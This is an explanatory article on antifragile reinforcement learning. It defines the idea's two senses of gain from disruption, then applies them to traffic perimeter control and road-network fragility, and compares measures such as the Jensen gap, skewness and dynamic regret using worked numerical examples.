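# Antifragile reinforcement learning: training policies to gain from disruption

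## What it means for a trained policy to gain from disruption

Antifragile reinforcement learning is a small area of machine-learning research that tries to train control systems to perform better because of disruptions to the conditions they work in. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It tries actions, receives a numerical score for what follows, and shifts towards the actions that scored well. Training produces a policy, a rule (now usually a neural network) that maps observations to actions. A disruption, or shock, is a change in conditions that lowers performance if the policy does not respond, such as a surge of cars into a city centre or the loss of a few lanes.

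An antifragile policy is meant to gain from shocks, which is a more unusual goal than surviving them. Researchers can easily claim this by accident because they use the word "antifragile" for at least two different kinds of gain. They have developed the idea furthest for traffic entering a city centre, and have done less work on drones under sensor attack. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation.

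### Fragile, robust, resilient, antifragile

Suppose a controller scores 100 on a normal day, then meets a shock, then has a normal day again. The figures below are invented.

| | Before | During the shock | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 100 | 30 | 60 |
| Robust | 100 | 96 | 100 |
| Resilient | 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Antifragile | 100 | 80 | 110 |

In a fragile system, doubling the shock more than doubles the loss. The top row shows only a large loss because a single shock can't reveal this pattern. A robust system stays near its usual level while the shock lasts. A resilient system may fall a long way but returns to where it was. An antifragile system performs better because of the disruption, over a stated range of disruptions and by a stated measure, though its performance may still dip while the shock lasts.

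A policy gains from a shock only if the shock caused the improvement. A policy that is still learning would probably have improved over a week without the shock too, in which case the 110 reflects only practice. To show that the shock caused the improvement, researchers have to run an identical copy of the policy for the same length of time without the shock and compare the two.

Definitions of antifragility and related terms vary between fields. In *Antifragile perimeter control*, the leading traffic study, Sun, Makridis and colleagues (2024) use "robustness" for minor disturbances and "resilience" for how quickly a system recovers from major ones. They also distinguish antifragility from adaptiveness, because a system can keep adjusting itself and still do worse as disruptions grow. In *Beyond Resilience*, which covers the security of industrial control systems, Flowerday, Papa and Flowerday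 (2026) add a fifth state, "reliable", for systems that do well only in familiar conditions. Their example of survival without gain is a heat shield that protects a spacecraft by burning away and then has to be replaced.

### Taleb's idea and its mathematical version

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former options trader, introduced the word "antifragile" in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. Taleb and West (2023), in *Working with Convex Responses*, trace the idea to financial derivatives. Some of these contracts gain value when the price of the underlying asset swings more widely, and traders already called this sensitivity "vega" when other fields had no name for it.

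*Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility* (Taleb and Douady, 2012; journal version 2013) defines the idea mathematically. One of its examples is a coffee cup, which survives thousands of small knocks but breaks from one large one. If harm added up in proportion to force, the small knocks would already have destroyed the cup, so harm must grow faster than force. A plot of the cup's condition against the force of the knock therefore bends downward, a shape called concave. A curve that bends upward is convex.

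Taleb and Douady define fragility relative to a breaking level K, as the rate at which the expected shortfall from outcomes below K grows as the downside spread of outcomes widens. Antifragility requires the upside to grow with the spread over a stated range and the downside to stay under a fixed bound, so they insist that no single number can establish it. A policy that gains from most surges but collapses in a rare one is therefore not antifragile by their definition, however good its average outcome is.

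### Jensen's inequality with three numbers

The link between the bend of a curve and gain or loss is Jensen's inequality. For a convex curve, the average of the outputs is at least as high as the output at the average input. For a concave curve it is at most as high. The difference is the Jensen gap:

Jensen gap = average of f(X) − f(average of X)

where X is the varying condition and f(X) is performance under it.

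Taleb and Douady give an example from public finance. A government expects 9% unemployment and forecasts a budget balance of −200 billion. The balance would be −75 billion at 8% unemployment and −550 billion at 10%. If unemployment is 8% half the time and 10% the other half, it still averages 9%, but the balance averages (−75 − 550) / 2 = −312.5 billion, which is 112.5 billion worse than the forecast. Variation alone makes the result worse, because a rise to 10% adds more to the deficit than a fall to 8% removes.

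If only the balance at 10% changes, to −250, the average becomes −162.5, which is better than −200, and the gap is +37.5. By this test the budget gains from variation, even though every rise in unemployment still hurts it. A positive Jensen gap means that varied conditions give a better average result than steady average ones, not that a shock is better than calm, which is what readers will usually take "gains from disruption" to mean.

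The signs reverse when the measured quantity is a cost. If the original example is written as deficits of 75, 200 and 550, the gap becomes +112.5, which is now unfavourable. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* (2024) therefore defines an antifragile system as one with a convex response when maximising a reward and a concave response when minimising a cost. Sun and colleagues use the cost version. They judge their traffic controller mainly by total time spent, which is the number of vehicles in the network summed over every second of a simulation. Lower is better, so their inequality is the reverse of the one in most papers on the subject.

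### Two kinds of gain

The budget example illustrates the first kind of gain, in which performance averaged over varied conditions exceeds performance under the average condition. Taleb and West describe a drug schedule that replaces two equal doses with one of 120% and one of 80%. If the benefit is a convex function of the dose, the uneven schedule works better with the same total dose. *Antifragile control systems in neuronal processing* uses the term "intrinsic antifragility" for gain that comes from the shape of the response. This gain doesn't require learning, so a frozen policy, one whose learning is switched off during the test, can have it.

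*Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) defines gain from disruption over a stated, bounded interval of shock sizes, within which expected performance must be a convex function of shock size. Inside that interval, more variable shocks with the same average size raise expected performance. The interval must be bounded because a large enough shock exhausts any buffer, so no physical system of finite capacity has a convex response everywhere.

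The second kind of gain is improvement over time: the agent is better later because it met a shock earlier. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI safety, compares disruptions to vaccinations that prepare a system for later encounters. *RESMETRIC* (2025), which presents a tool for measuring resilience, treats antifragility as resilience that itself improves from one disruption to the next. Flowerday and colleagues write the gain as

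G = U(Φ(θ, s), s) − U(θ, s)

Here θ is the system before the shock, s is the shock, U is performance, and Φ is the update the system makes after the shock. The same s appears in both terms, which makes this a stricter test than the "After" column of the table. It measures how the system performs when the shock returns, so a better score on the next calm day is not enough. They add that nobody should tune the update to the one episode that prompted it, so that the gain carries over to other shocks of the same class.

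The two meanings are easy to confuse, and *Ecosystem antifragility* uses both in a single sentence, where an antifragile system "benefits from environmental variability, works better after being disturbed". These are separate properties, as an example from Flowerday and colleagues helps show. Let the shock ε take any value from −0.5 to 0.5 with equal probability. A system starts with performance 1 − 0.3ε², a concave curve with a Jensen gap of −0.025. After an update, its performance is 1 + 0.2ε². The gap is now about +0.017, and performance has improved by 0.5ε² on any given shock, so the system has gained in both senses. But suppose the update had only reached 1 − 0.1ε². The system would still have improved by 0.2ε² on every shock other than zero, but its Jensen gap would be about −0.008, so it would have learned from the shocks and remained fragile. Conversely, a frozen policy with a convex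 response gains from variation but never improves.

Flowerday and colleagues reserve "antifragile" for systems that pass both tests. This is stricter than most of the literature, but it prevents researchers from proving one property and claiming the other. *When Stress Becomes Signal* (2026), which studies systems built from several language models, checks whether the response to stress has a shape compatible with later antifragile adaptation. It does not claim that the system has improved.

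### Perimeter control and the hill-shaped curve

In the traffic work, the policy decides how many cars may enter a city centre. Whether this control helps depends on the macroscopic fundamental diagram (MFD), a curve that relates the number of vehicles in a district to the rate at which they complete trips there. Geroliminis and Daganzo showed in 2008, using measurements from real streets, that such curves exist for whole urban areas.

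The curve looks like a hill. Take an invented district where 6 trips finish per second when it holds 4,000 vehicles. With 2,000 vehicles, 4.5 trips finish per second, because fewer people are driving. With 6,000 it is 4.5 again, because the cars are in each other's way. At 8,000 nothing moves. The top of the hill, 4,000 vehicles, is the critical accumulation. (Real curves are lopsided, but the logic is the same.)

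The same inflow has different effects on the two slopes. Suppose 5 cars per second join the traffic in the district. If the district starts with 2,000 vehicles, the number rises to about 2,370 and settles there, because trips then finish as fast as cars arrive. If it starts with 6,000, cars arrive faster than trips finish. The extra cars slow everyone down, so even fewer trips finish, and the district ends in gridlock.

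Perimeter control limits the share of waiting traffic that may cross the district's boundary, usually with traffic signals, to keep the district off the far slope. In the simulations of Sun and colleagues, the share can range from 10% to 90%, because a real signal can't stay red indefinitely. A controller that holds back too many cars just moves the queue outside the district.

The hill-shaped curve relating trip completion to the number of vehicles is concave, which makes the first kind of gain hard to achieve. A district that spends half its time at 2,000 vehicles and half at 6,000 completes an average of 4.5 trips per second, while one that stays at 4,000 completes 6. Sun and colleagues concede that fully antifragile traffic control "may be unattainable" and claim only relative antifragility for their controller. As disruptions grow, it loses less performance than its rivals, though it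 may still lose some.

### How reinforcement learning produces the controller

The agent is trained in a simulated city. The state is what the agent can observe, such as the number of vehicles in each region. The action is what it does next, here setting the share of traffic it lets across the boundary. The reward is a number it receives after acting, based mainly on the number of trips completed during that step. An episode is one run of the simulation from start to finish. In Sun and colleagues' simulation, an episode covers three hours of traffic around a peak in three-minute steps, so the agent acts 60 times.

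An action can look good now and cause a jam later, so the agent has to care about future rewards too. The discount factor, γ, sets how much. The agent tries to maximise

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. Sun and colleagues set γ to 0.9. A trip completed half an hour from now, ten steps ahead, then counts for 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of a trip completed at once.

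Their main training algorithm uses two neural networks. The actor is the policy, which takes the state and outputs an action. The critic takes a state and an action and estimates the discounted total of the rewards that follow. After a step, the algorithm compares the critic's estimate with a better-informed one, the reward received plus γ times the critic's estimate for the next state, and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference. It then adjusts the actor towards actions with higher critic estimates. During training, it also adds random noise to the actions so that the agent tries some it would otherwise never take.

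A policy could gain in the second sense if it keeps learning when a surge arrives. The surge adds new experience to the training data, both networks change, and the controller may handle the next surge better. It may also handle it worse, since nothing in the procedure guarantees improvement. If the networks are frozen, any gain has to come from how the existing policy responds to varied conditions.

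### Questions to answer before using the word

A person who wants to call a policy antifragile has to answer at least these:

1. Which disruption, and over what range of sizes? A controller might gain from moderate demand surges and lose badly when lanes close.
2. What is the measure, and is it a reward or a cost? With a cost, every inequality flips.
3. Does the claim concern variability or later improvement? For later improvement, the tester has to bring the same kind of shock back, and has to say whether the policy was still learning during the test.
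4. Better than what? The comparison might be with calm conditions, steady average conditions, a twin that trained for as long without shocks, or a rival method. Beating a rival supports only the relative claim.
5. What happens in the worst cases, including those just beyond the stated range? A good average can coexist with an occasional gridlock.

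## Deciding whether a system can gain from shocks at all

Before measuring a gain or training for one, researchers need to know whether the best possible policy could produce it. That depends mostly on what the shock changes. If it changes only the rewards for actions, an agent that sees the change in time can't lose from the variation on average, and often gains. If it changes how the system moves from one state to the next, as a lane closure does, that guarantee no longer holds, and for road networks mathematical results mostly suggest a loss.

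### Why having a choice makes variation useful

Suppose the dynamics are fixed, meaning that each action in each state always leads to the same next states with the same probabilities. Let d_π(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. The policy's value under a table of rewards r is then

J(π, r) = sum over all s and a of d_π(s, a) × r(s, a)

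The visit counts depend on the policy and the dynamics but not on the rewards, so the value is linear in r. The best achievable value is

V*(r) = the largest J(π, r) over all policies π

A maximum of linear functions is convex. To see why, suppose two reward tables are equally likely and some policy is best for their average. That policy earns an average of V*(average table) across the two tables. An agent that knows which table applies can use the same policy or pick a better one for each table, so its average is at least as high, which is Jensen's inequality.

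An agent that can't see which reward table applies must commit to one policy, and the best it can earn is V*(average table), so variation around that average neither helps nor hurts it. The whole gain from variation is the value of knowing the rewards before acting, and that value is zero if the same policy is best under every table.

The agent therefore has to observe the change before it makes the decision that the change should affect. It also has to be able to switch actions without losing more reward from switching than the better action adds, and the environment's dynamics have to stay the same. A frozen policy can meet these conditions if its observations include the current rewards. But the result applies to the best policy, which a trained network only approximates. A network that reacts wrongly to unusual rewards can lose reward where the theory predicts a gain.

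If a shock also lowers the average reward, the gain from choosing well must exceed that loss for the agent to do better than it would without the shock.

### A two-action example

Let two actions pay 10 + z and 10 − z, where z is +s or −s at even odds, drawn afresh each round. An agent that always takes the same action averages 10, whatever the shock size s. An agent that reads the sign of z correctly with probability p before acting averages

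p(10 + s) + (1 − p)(10 − s) = 10 + (2p − 1)s

With p = 0.5, the agent is guessing and gains nothing. With p = 0.9, it averages 10 + 0.8s, which grows without limit as s increases. Real shocks usually do some harm as well. Subtracting capacity damage of 0.1s², whichever action the agent takes, changes the average to 10 + 0.8s − 0.1s².

| Shock size s | No damage | With damage | With damage and a switching cost of 2 |
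|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 11.6 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| 4 | 13.2 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 14.8 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| 8 | 16.4 | 10 | 9 |

With damage, the average peaks at 11.6 when s = 4, returns to 10 when s = 8, and falls below 10 for larger shocks. The range of shocks that help depends heavily on how often the agent reads the sign correctly. If it does so with probability p, the gain disappears at s = 10(2p − 1), so an agent that is right 60% of the time gains only up to s = 2, and never by more than 0.1.

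The last column adds a penalty of 2 each time the agent changes its action. An agent that follows its readings changes action in half of all rounds, so it loses an average of 1 per round. Following the readings is worthwhile only if 0.8s exceeds 1, so below s = 1.25 the agent should keep the same action and accept the damage. The agent does better than in calm only if its gain from following the readings exceeds the damage and the switching penalty combined, which happens for s between about 1.55 and 6.45. Between 1.25 and 1.55, the agent should still follow its readings, but it does worse than in calm. If the penalty per switch is more than 3.2, no shock leaves the agent better off than in calm.

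This agent gains from shocks but is hurt by variation in their size. If s alternates between 2 and 6, the average payoff with damage and no switching cost is 11.2, compared with 11.6 if s is always 4. The payoff is convex in z, which the agent can exploit, but concave in s, so whether the agent is antifragile depends on whether z or s is varying.

### Firms, unstable prices and what is feasible

Economists made this argument decades before anyone applied it to machine learning. In *The Desirability of Price Instability Under Perfect Competition* (1961), Walter Oi argued that competitive firms earn more on average when prices fluctuate. Suppose making q units costs q²/2. At a price of P, the best output is q = P, and the profit is P²/2. A steady price of 10 gives a profit of 50. If the price is 8 half the time and 12 the other half, the profits are 32 and 72, which average 52. The firm gains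 because it produces more when the price is high. If it had to fix its output at 10 before learning the price, it would average 50 and gain nothing from the fluctuation, like the agent that can't see its rewards.

Frederick Waugh had made a similar claim for consumers in 1944. Together, the two results seem to imply that a society could enrich itself by deliberately making prices swing. Paul Samuelson (1972) replied in *The Consumer Does Benefit from Feasible Price Stability* that the stable alternative must be one the economy could deliver.

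In a simplified market, harvests alternate between 12 and 8 units, and buyers will pay 20 − q per unit for a harvest of q. The price alternates between 8 and 12, buyers get an average surplus of 52, and farmers earn 96 each year. If free storage smooths sales to 10 units a year, the buyers' surplus falls to 50 but the farmers' income rises to 100. Buyers therefore gain 2 a year on average from the instability, but farmers lose 4, so buyers who also own the farms lose 2 overall.

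The same mistake is easy to make with a traffic controller. If its score covered only the protected district, the controller could appear to gain from a surge by leaving the extra cars in a queue outside. Sun and colleagues avoid the simplest form of this mistake by counting completed trips in both the city centre and the surrounding region. A car that crosses the boundary between them doesn't count until it finishes its trip.

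### When the shock changes the dynamics

A shock that changes the transition probabilities also changes the visit counts d_π. The transition probabilities multiply along the agent's path, so a policy's value is no longer linear in them, and the argument for convexity fails.

A delivery robot has two attempts to get through a gate, each succeeding with probability q. It needs only one success, so it delivers with probability 1 − (1 − q)². If q is always 0.5, it delivers 75% of the time. If the gate is fully open on half of all days and locked on the other half, q still averages 0.5, but the robot delivers only 50% of the time. Knowing the gate's condition doesn't help, because the robot has nothing else to try. If the robot instead had to pass two such gates in a row, with one attempt at each, its chance would be q². The same variation, with both gates open or locked together, would then raise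 its success rate from 25% to 50%. Changed dynamics can therefore improve or worsen the result, so researchers have to work out the shape of the response for each system.

Most traffic disruptions are of this kind. Losing lanes lowers a district's trip completion rate at every level of traffic. A surge adds cars that slow the others down, and the slowdown affects every later step.

### The proof that road networks are fragile

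Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worked out this shape for roads in *The Fragile Nature of Road Transportation Systems*. They test whether the time drivers lose is convex in the size of the disruption by checking whether its second derivative is positive. They use the average time a vehicle spends on the road for the onset of a disruption, and total time spent for the recovery. The same six researchers published the journal version in 2026 as *The fragile nature of road transportation networks*.

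Their proof covers demand disruptions (extra cars) and supply disruptions (lost capacity), and it rests on three assumptions:

1. A disruption arrives as a jump from one steady state to another, while recovery is gradual.
2. Extra demand counts as a disruption only once it takes traffic past the critical level, where flow is highest. A supply disruption has to leave traffic below that level.
3. The disrupted network can still complete trips faster than ordinary demand arrives, so it never ends in gridlock.

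**Extra demand.** The simplest case is a single road where speed falls linearly with density k, v = α₁ + α₂k, with α₂ negative. Bruce Greenshields and colleagues fitted this model to highway data in 1934. The travel time on a road of length l is l/v. Its second derivative with respect to k is 2α₂²l/v³, which is positive as long as the cars are moving.

The invented district from the previous section follows the same model. A trip takes about 11 minutes when the district holds 4,000 vehicles, 15 minutes at 5,000, 22 at 6,000 and 44 at 7,000. Each extra thousand vehicles adds more time than the last. Beyond the critical accumulation, trip time rises this way for any concave curve of trip completion, because the time per trip is the number of vehicles divided by a completion rate that falls faster and faster.

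Sun and colleagues describe the loss as growing "exponentially", but they prove only that it grows more than in proportion to the disruption.

**Lost capacity.** They model a supply disruption of size r by multiplying the whole curve by 1 − r, as snow might do by slowing all the traffic. Ordinary demand stays the same, so vehicles accumulate until the weakened district completes trips as fast as they arrive. With 4.5 cars arriving per second, the invented district behaves like this:

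| Capacity lost | Vehicles in the district | Minutes per trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2,000 | 7.4 |
| 10% | 2,370 | 8.8 |
| 20% | 3,000 | 11.1 |
| 25% | 4,000 | 14.8 |

The last 5% does more harm than the 10% before it. At 25% the district has no spare capacity, and any further loss causes gridlock, which the third assumption rules out.

To analyse recovery, they use the method of cuts, which approximates the MFD by a chain of straight lines, each calculated from physical quantities such as speeds, lane lengths and signal timings. While the traffic clears, the number of vehicles changes at a rate equal to ordinary demand minus trip completion. If the whole recovery stays on one line, total time spent rises in proportion to the initial surge, so the network is neither fragile nor antifragile. If the recovery crosses from one line to another, the second derivative of total time spent with respect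 to the surge is positive, so the network is fragile. A larger surge keeps the network on the congested lines for longer before it reaches the faster ones, while the time spent crossing any line in between is the same for every surge.

The result for recovery from lost capacity then follows from the chain rule. Total time spent is convex and non-decreasing in the number of accumulated vehicles, which is convex and increasing in r, so total time spent is convex in r.

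### How far the proof reaches

The second assumption matters because on the rising lines of the method of cuts, before the critical accumulation, each added vehicle can lengthen the time per trip by less than the one before. On an invented line where 2 + n/2,000 trips finish per second when the district holds n vehicles, a trip takes 667 seconds at 2,000 vehicles, 857 at 3,000 and 1,000 at 4,000. Alternating between 2,000 and 4,000 vehicles averages 833 seconds, which is better than the 857 at a steady 3,000. Sun and colleagues label these stretches antifragile, but exclude them because they don't count light traffic as a disruption. The claim that road networks are fragile therefore applies only once demand has passed the critical level.

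The weakest step in the proof seems to be the assumption that, for networks whose MFD is a cubic curve, the speed formula reaches zero at some density. The authors justify this by saying that speed must be a real number, but a formula can give real speeds everywhere without reaching zero. They point out elsewhere that a published cubic MFD has this flaw, with cars still moving at gridlock. For such a curve, their expression for the second derivative turns negative near the density where speed is lowest. They also consider these fitted curves unreliable near gridlock, so the problem probably has more to do with the cubic than with real streets. The results from the method of cuts don't depend on this step.

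Sun and colleagues also compare how fragile different networks are. They let a model network empty from 180 starting levels, spread evenly between 5% and 95% full, and calculate how skewed the total times are. Over the realistic range, the distribution is skewed towards large losses, whereas it would be symmetric if time lost grew in proportion to the starting level. Higher free-flow speeds generally increase the skew, so they argue that a 30 km/h limit like the one Zurich has introduced makes a city less fragile, though it may reduce how much traffic the city can serve.

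A simulation of recovery in Zurich's city centre tests how random variation affects the result. The simulated centre has about 69 km of lanes, an average trip of 7.1 km and ordinary demand of 0.6 vehicles per second, which corresponds to about 975 vehicles in the centre, roughly a tenth of what would jam it. The length of the green light varies randomly, with a mean of 14.8 seconds in a 50-second cycle and a standard deviation of 2.5 seconds. The signal data come from one main intersection, which stands in for the whole centre, and the MFD is calculated using the method of cuts. The simulation can therefore test whether the theory holds when signals are irregular, but not whether traffic in the real centre follows the theory.

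In *Resilience and efficiency in transportation networks*, Ganin, Kitsak and colleagues (2017) modelled commuting in 40 US urban areas, slowed random road segments to 1 km/h and let drivers choose new routes. Disrupting 5% of segments increased delays by 9.5% in Los Angeles and 56.0% in San Francisco, although normal delays in the two cities are similar. In Los Angeles the traffic spread onto smaller roads, while in San Francisco it crowded the main highways. The freedom to switch routes reduced the loss in these cities but didn't produce a gain. The comparison between cities is only rough, since the correlation between modelled and observed delays was 0.63 in the 20 areas that the researchers hadn't used for calibration.

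Delays in their model rise quickly at first and then level off, because nothing can get worse once every road is down to 1 km/h. Where the curve flattens, the Jensen test would register a gain from variation, but only because delays have little room left to grow. Any test that runs up to total failure will have this problem. The proof by Sun and colleagues avoids it by excluding gridlock.

### What remains for a controller

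Nobody controls the traffic in the proof. The surge enters all at once and ordinary demand keeps arriving. A perimeter controller can change this, because it decides how fast cars enter. In the traffic model of Sun and colleagues, the number of vehicles in the centre that also have their destination there changes at the rate

q₁₁ + u₂₁M₂₁ − M₁₁

where q₁₁ is new demand for trips within the centre, M₂₁ is the flow trying to enter, u₂₁ is the share that the controller admits, and M₁₁ is completed trips. The controller can choose where and when cars wait, but it can't remove them.

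In the invented district, this choice can prevent gridlock. Suppose the district holds 4,000 cars, ordinary demand is 4.5 cars per second, and N extra cars are waiting at the boundary. If more than 2,000 of them enter at once, the district ends in gridlock. If a controller keeps the district at 4,000 cars, the district completes 6 trips per second, which leaves 1.5 per second for the backlog, so any backlog eventually clears.

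The loss is still convex, however. A backlog of N cars takes N/1.5 seconds to clear, and on average half of it is waiting during that time, so the total waiting time is N²/3 vehicle-seconds. That is 75 vehicle-hours for 900 cars and 300 for 1,800, so doubling the surge quadruples the waiting. This is the best case, since the district is working at its fastest rate and the queue outside slows nobody else down. No training would therefore produce a policy that gains from larger surges by this measure. A better policy can still lose much less than a worse one, which is the relative claim Sun and colleagues make for their controller.

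The calculation still leaves room for improvement over time, since few controllers start out at the best case.

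## Choosing a measure of gain

Researchers have proposed at least four ways to measure gain from disruption, which differ mainly in what they compare. The Jensen gap compares performance under varied conditions with performance under steady average ones. Skewness compares a policy's unusually high costs with its unusually low ones. Dynamic regret compares the policy with a sequence of actions chosen in hindsight, and a before-and-after test compares it with an earlier version of itself. None of them compares disrupted periods with calm ones, so a policy can score well on all four and still perform worse during every disruption than it does in calm periods.

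### What the Jensen gap hides

For a cost such as total time spent (TTS), a negative Jensen gap is favourable. It means that average TTS is lower under a mix of small and large disruptions than when every disruption is medium-sized. This is probably the easiest of the four measures to compute, because the tester needs only a frozen policy and a list of disruption sizes.

The result depends heavily on the list. Taleb and West note that most payoffs in finance are convex only over a certain range, and that a system has to survive the extremes before it can do well overall. An average can hide a failure to survive. Suppose a policy scores 100 in a medium surge, where higher is better. In mixed surges, it scores 110 in 19 runs out of 20 and 0 in the other, because traffic gridlocks. The average is 104.5, so the gap is a favourable +4.5 despite the gridlock.

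Taleb and Douady object to Jensen's inequality on these grounds. It deals only with averages, and it assumes a curve that bends the same way throughout, while many real responses bend one way and then the other. Testers can estimate their own measure of fragility, described earlier, from two levels of variation:

fragility = (shortfall under wide variation − shortfall under mild variation) / increase in downside spread

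The downside spread is the average amount by which scores fall below a reference level, here 100. The shortfall is the same average, but counts only the runs that end below a failure level K, here 50. Suppose that under milder variation the worst run in 20 scores 80 and the rest stay above 100. The downside spread is then 1 and the shortfall is 0. Under the wider variation both are 5, because of the gridlocked run. Fragility is the increase in shortfall divided by the increase in downside spread, or (5 − 0) / (5 − 1) = 1.25, which shows the problem that the Jensen gap hid.

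Traffic adds another difficulty, because one surge leaves queues for the next. *A concept of antifragility for dynamical systems* handles such carry-over by comparing long-run growth rates. For example, a tumour might grow at 0.1 per day without treatment, shrink at 0.1 on a medium dose and shrink at 0.5 on a high dose. Alternating the high dose with no dose gives an average rate of −0.2, while the steady medium dose gives −0.1. After ten days, 14% of the tumour remains under the alternating schedule and 37% under the steady one, with the same total dose. Over a long enough period, the tumour's starting size no longer affects which schedule works better.

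The paper extends this result to a class of linear systems, but a congested district isn't linear. A tester therefore can't run each disruption separately and average the results. The safer test is to run the whole varied sequence and the whole steady sequence from the same starting traffic.

### Skewness, and four invented controllers

Sun and colleagues measure antifragility by the skewness of TTS. They raise the disruption step by step over 25 episodes, record the TTS in each, and calculate

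s = average of ((TTS − μ) / σ)³

where μ is the mean of the 25 values and σ is their standard deviation. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives large deviations much more weight. If the disruption sizes are evenly spaced and cost rises in a straight line, the costs lie symmetrically around their mean and s is 0. If cost rises faster and faster, most values are low and a few are very high, so s is positive, which Sun and colleagues read as fragility. They read a negative value as antifragility.

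The table applies this formula to four invented controllers at five evenly spaced disruption sizes.

| Controller | Cost at sizes 1 to 5 | Average cost | Jensen gap | Skewness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10, 12, 18, 30, 50 | 24 | +6 | +0.82 |
| C | 10, 40, 48, 50, 50 | 39.6 | −8.4 | −1.30 |
| D | 10, 10, 10, 10, 11 | 10.2 | +0.2 | +1.50 |

B's cost is never higher than A's and is lower at three of the five sizes, but B counts as fragile and A as neutral. C fails by the second size, yet it counts as antifragile. D's costs hardly change, and its score of +1.50 is the highest that any five numbers can produce. Ranked from best to worst, the controllers' order by skewness is the exact reverse of their order by average cost.

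This happens because skewness depends only on the shape of the set of costs. Subtracting μ removes their level and dividing by σ removes their scale, so doubling every cost or adding 1,000 to each leaves s unchanged. The order of the costs makes no difference either. A controller whose costs fell from 50 to 30, 18, 12 and 10 as disruptions grew would have benefited from every increase, but it would score +0.82, the same as B.

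C also does best on the Jensen gap, because only C's curve bends the favourable way. But the gap is in the same units as the cost, so readers can see that D's unfavourable gap is tiny.

Sun and colleagues report TTS as well as skewness, and even their own controller ends their main simulations with positive skewness. Their learning controllers also keep training while the disruptions grow, so skewness can't show whether a flatter cost curve comes from the policy's response at the start of the test or from what it learned along the way.

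### How gridlock improves the score

Controller C scores well because its costs can hardly rise any further. The same happens to any controller if the test continues far enough. Suppose the test of B goes on to larger disruptions, and its district gridlocks at the fifth. Each further increase then adds only 2 to the cost, because the extra cars can't slow traffic that has already stopped. B's skewness falls from +0.82 to +0.34 after one gridlocked test, to +0.03 after two and to −0.20 after three, which changes its label from fragile to antifragile.

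The Jensen gap has the same weakness, as Ganin and colleagues' commuting model showed when its delays levelled off. B's gap is +6 over sizes 1 to 5 but −9.2 over sizes 3 to 7, where the costs are 18, 30, 50, 52 and 54.

Sun and colleagues saw this effect in their own results. When they removed road capacity, the skewness of a standard reinforcement-learning controller levelled off near the end of the test because the road network had fully gridlocked. They explain that TTS then grows only linearly, so skewness levels off and then declines towards zero. When they added random variation to the size of the disruptions, the same controller appeared to improve at the peak, because a larger disruption did little extra harm to a network that had already stopped, while a smaller one could let traffic move again.

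In this experiment the effect probably works against Sun and colleagues, because it lowers a rival's score. In general it favours whichever controller fails first. A tester can avoid it by ending the comparison before any controller gridlocks and reporting the disruption size at which each one gridlocks.

### Dynamic regret

Researchers who study online learning, in which an algorithm makes decisions one after another as data arrive, compare its performance with what was achievable. Dynamic regret is

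R = sum of ℓₜ(aₜ) − sum of ℓₜ(uₜ)

where ℓₜ(a) is the cost of action a at step t, aₜ is the action the algorithm took, and uₜ is the action of a comparison sequence that may change over time. Low regret means that the algorithm did nearly as well as the comparison sequence.

In the following invented case, a controller can either open a gate or restrict it.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
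| Cost of opening | 1 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of restricting | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Controller's choice | open | open | open | restrict |

The controller's total loss is 1 + 1 + 5 + 2 = 9. The best sequence switches after step 2 and has a loss of 6, so the dynamic regret is 3. The best single action, always restricting, would have had a loss of 10. The controller therefore looks one point better than the best single action, although it reacted a step late.

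Regret measures how much better a policy could have done, so it can fall even as performance gets worse. If a traffic surge is so large that no sequence of actions could prevent gridlock, every policy earns about the same reward, and regret is close to zero even though traffic is at a standstill.

The formula also assumes that an action affects only the cost of the current step. In traffic, the cars that a controller admits now are still there at the next step, so a fair comparison has to simulate all the traffic states that the alternative sequence of actions would have produced. Researchers can approximate this in a simulator by giving an optimiser the full demand in advance, but on real streets they can observe only the results of the actions the controller took.

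### Jin's order-K definition

In *Preparing for Black Swans*, Jin (2024) defines antifragility using dynamic regret and measures volatility, V, in two ways. The path length adds up how far the comparison sequence moves from step to step. In the gate example, the sequence moves once, so the path length is 1 if a switch counts as 1. Temporal variability adds up the largest change in any action's cost from each step to the next.

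The comparison sequence stays constant for blocks of K steps and may change only between blocks. With K = 2, it can still switch after step 2 of the gate example. With K = 4, it can't switch at all. A system is order-K antifragile if, for every such sequence,

R = h(V)

where h is never negative, never exceeds V, and is strictly concave, meaning that it bends downward everywhere. A smaller K is harder to satisfy because the target moves more often. Jin says that order 1, where the target may change at every step, implies a capacity for perfect prediction.

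The function h(V) = √V meets these conditions for V of at least 1. A volatility of 100 gives a regret of 10, and a volatility of 400 gives a regret of 20, so regret doubles even though regret per unit of volatility halves. If V can grow without limit, regret rises with volatility for every other allowed h too. A strictly concave function that starts to fall keeps falling faster, so it would eventually drop below zero, which the definition forbids. Under Jin's definition, regret therefore always rises with volatility, though more and more slowly, which is weaker than a gain.

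An agent can also gain from shocks without meeting the definition. In the earlier two-action example, without damage or switching costs, the agent that is right 90% of the time averages 10 + 0.8s per round, so it earns more as shocks get larger. The best sequence of actions earns 10 + s per round, so the agent's regret is 0.2s per round. Temporal variability, V, averages s per round, because the two actions swap payoffs in half of all rounds and each payoff then changes by 2s. Regret is therefore 0.2V, which is linear in V, so the agent fails the definition.

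### Whether anyone can meet the definition

Jin acknowledges that even this weaker property looks implausible under the usual view in online learning. Several proofs establish lower bounds on the worst-case regret of any algorithm. In *Non-stationary stochastic optimization*, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2015) built sequences of costs whose best action moves at random, so no policy can reliably predict it. They showed that regret can grow more slowly than the number of steps, T, only if the total variation becomes small relative to T.

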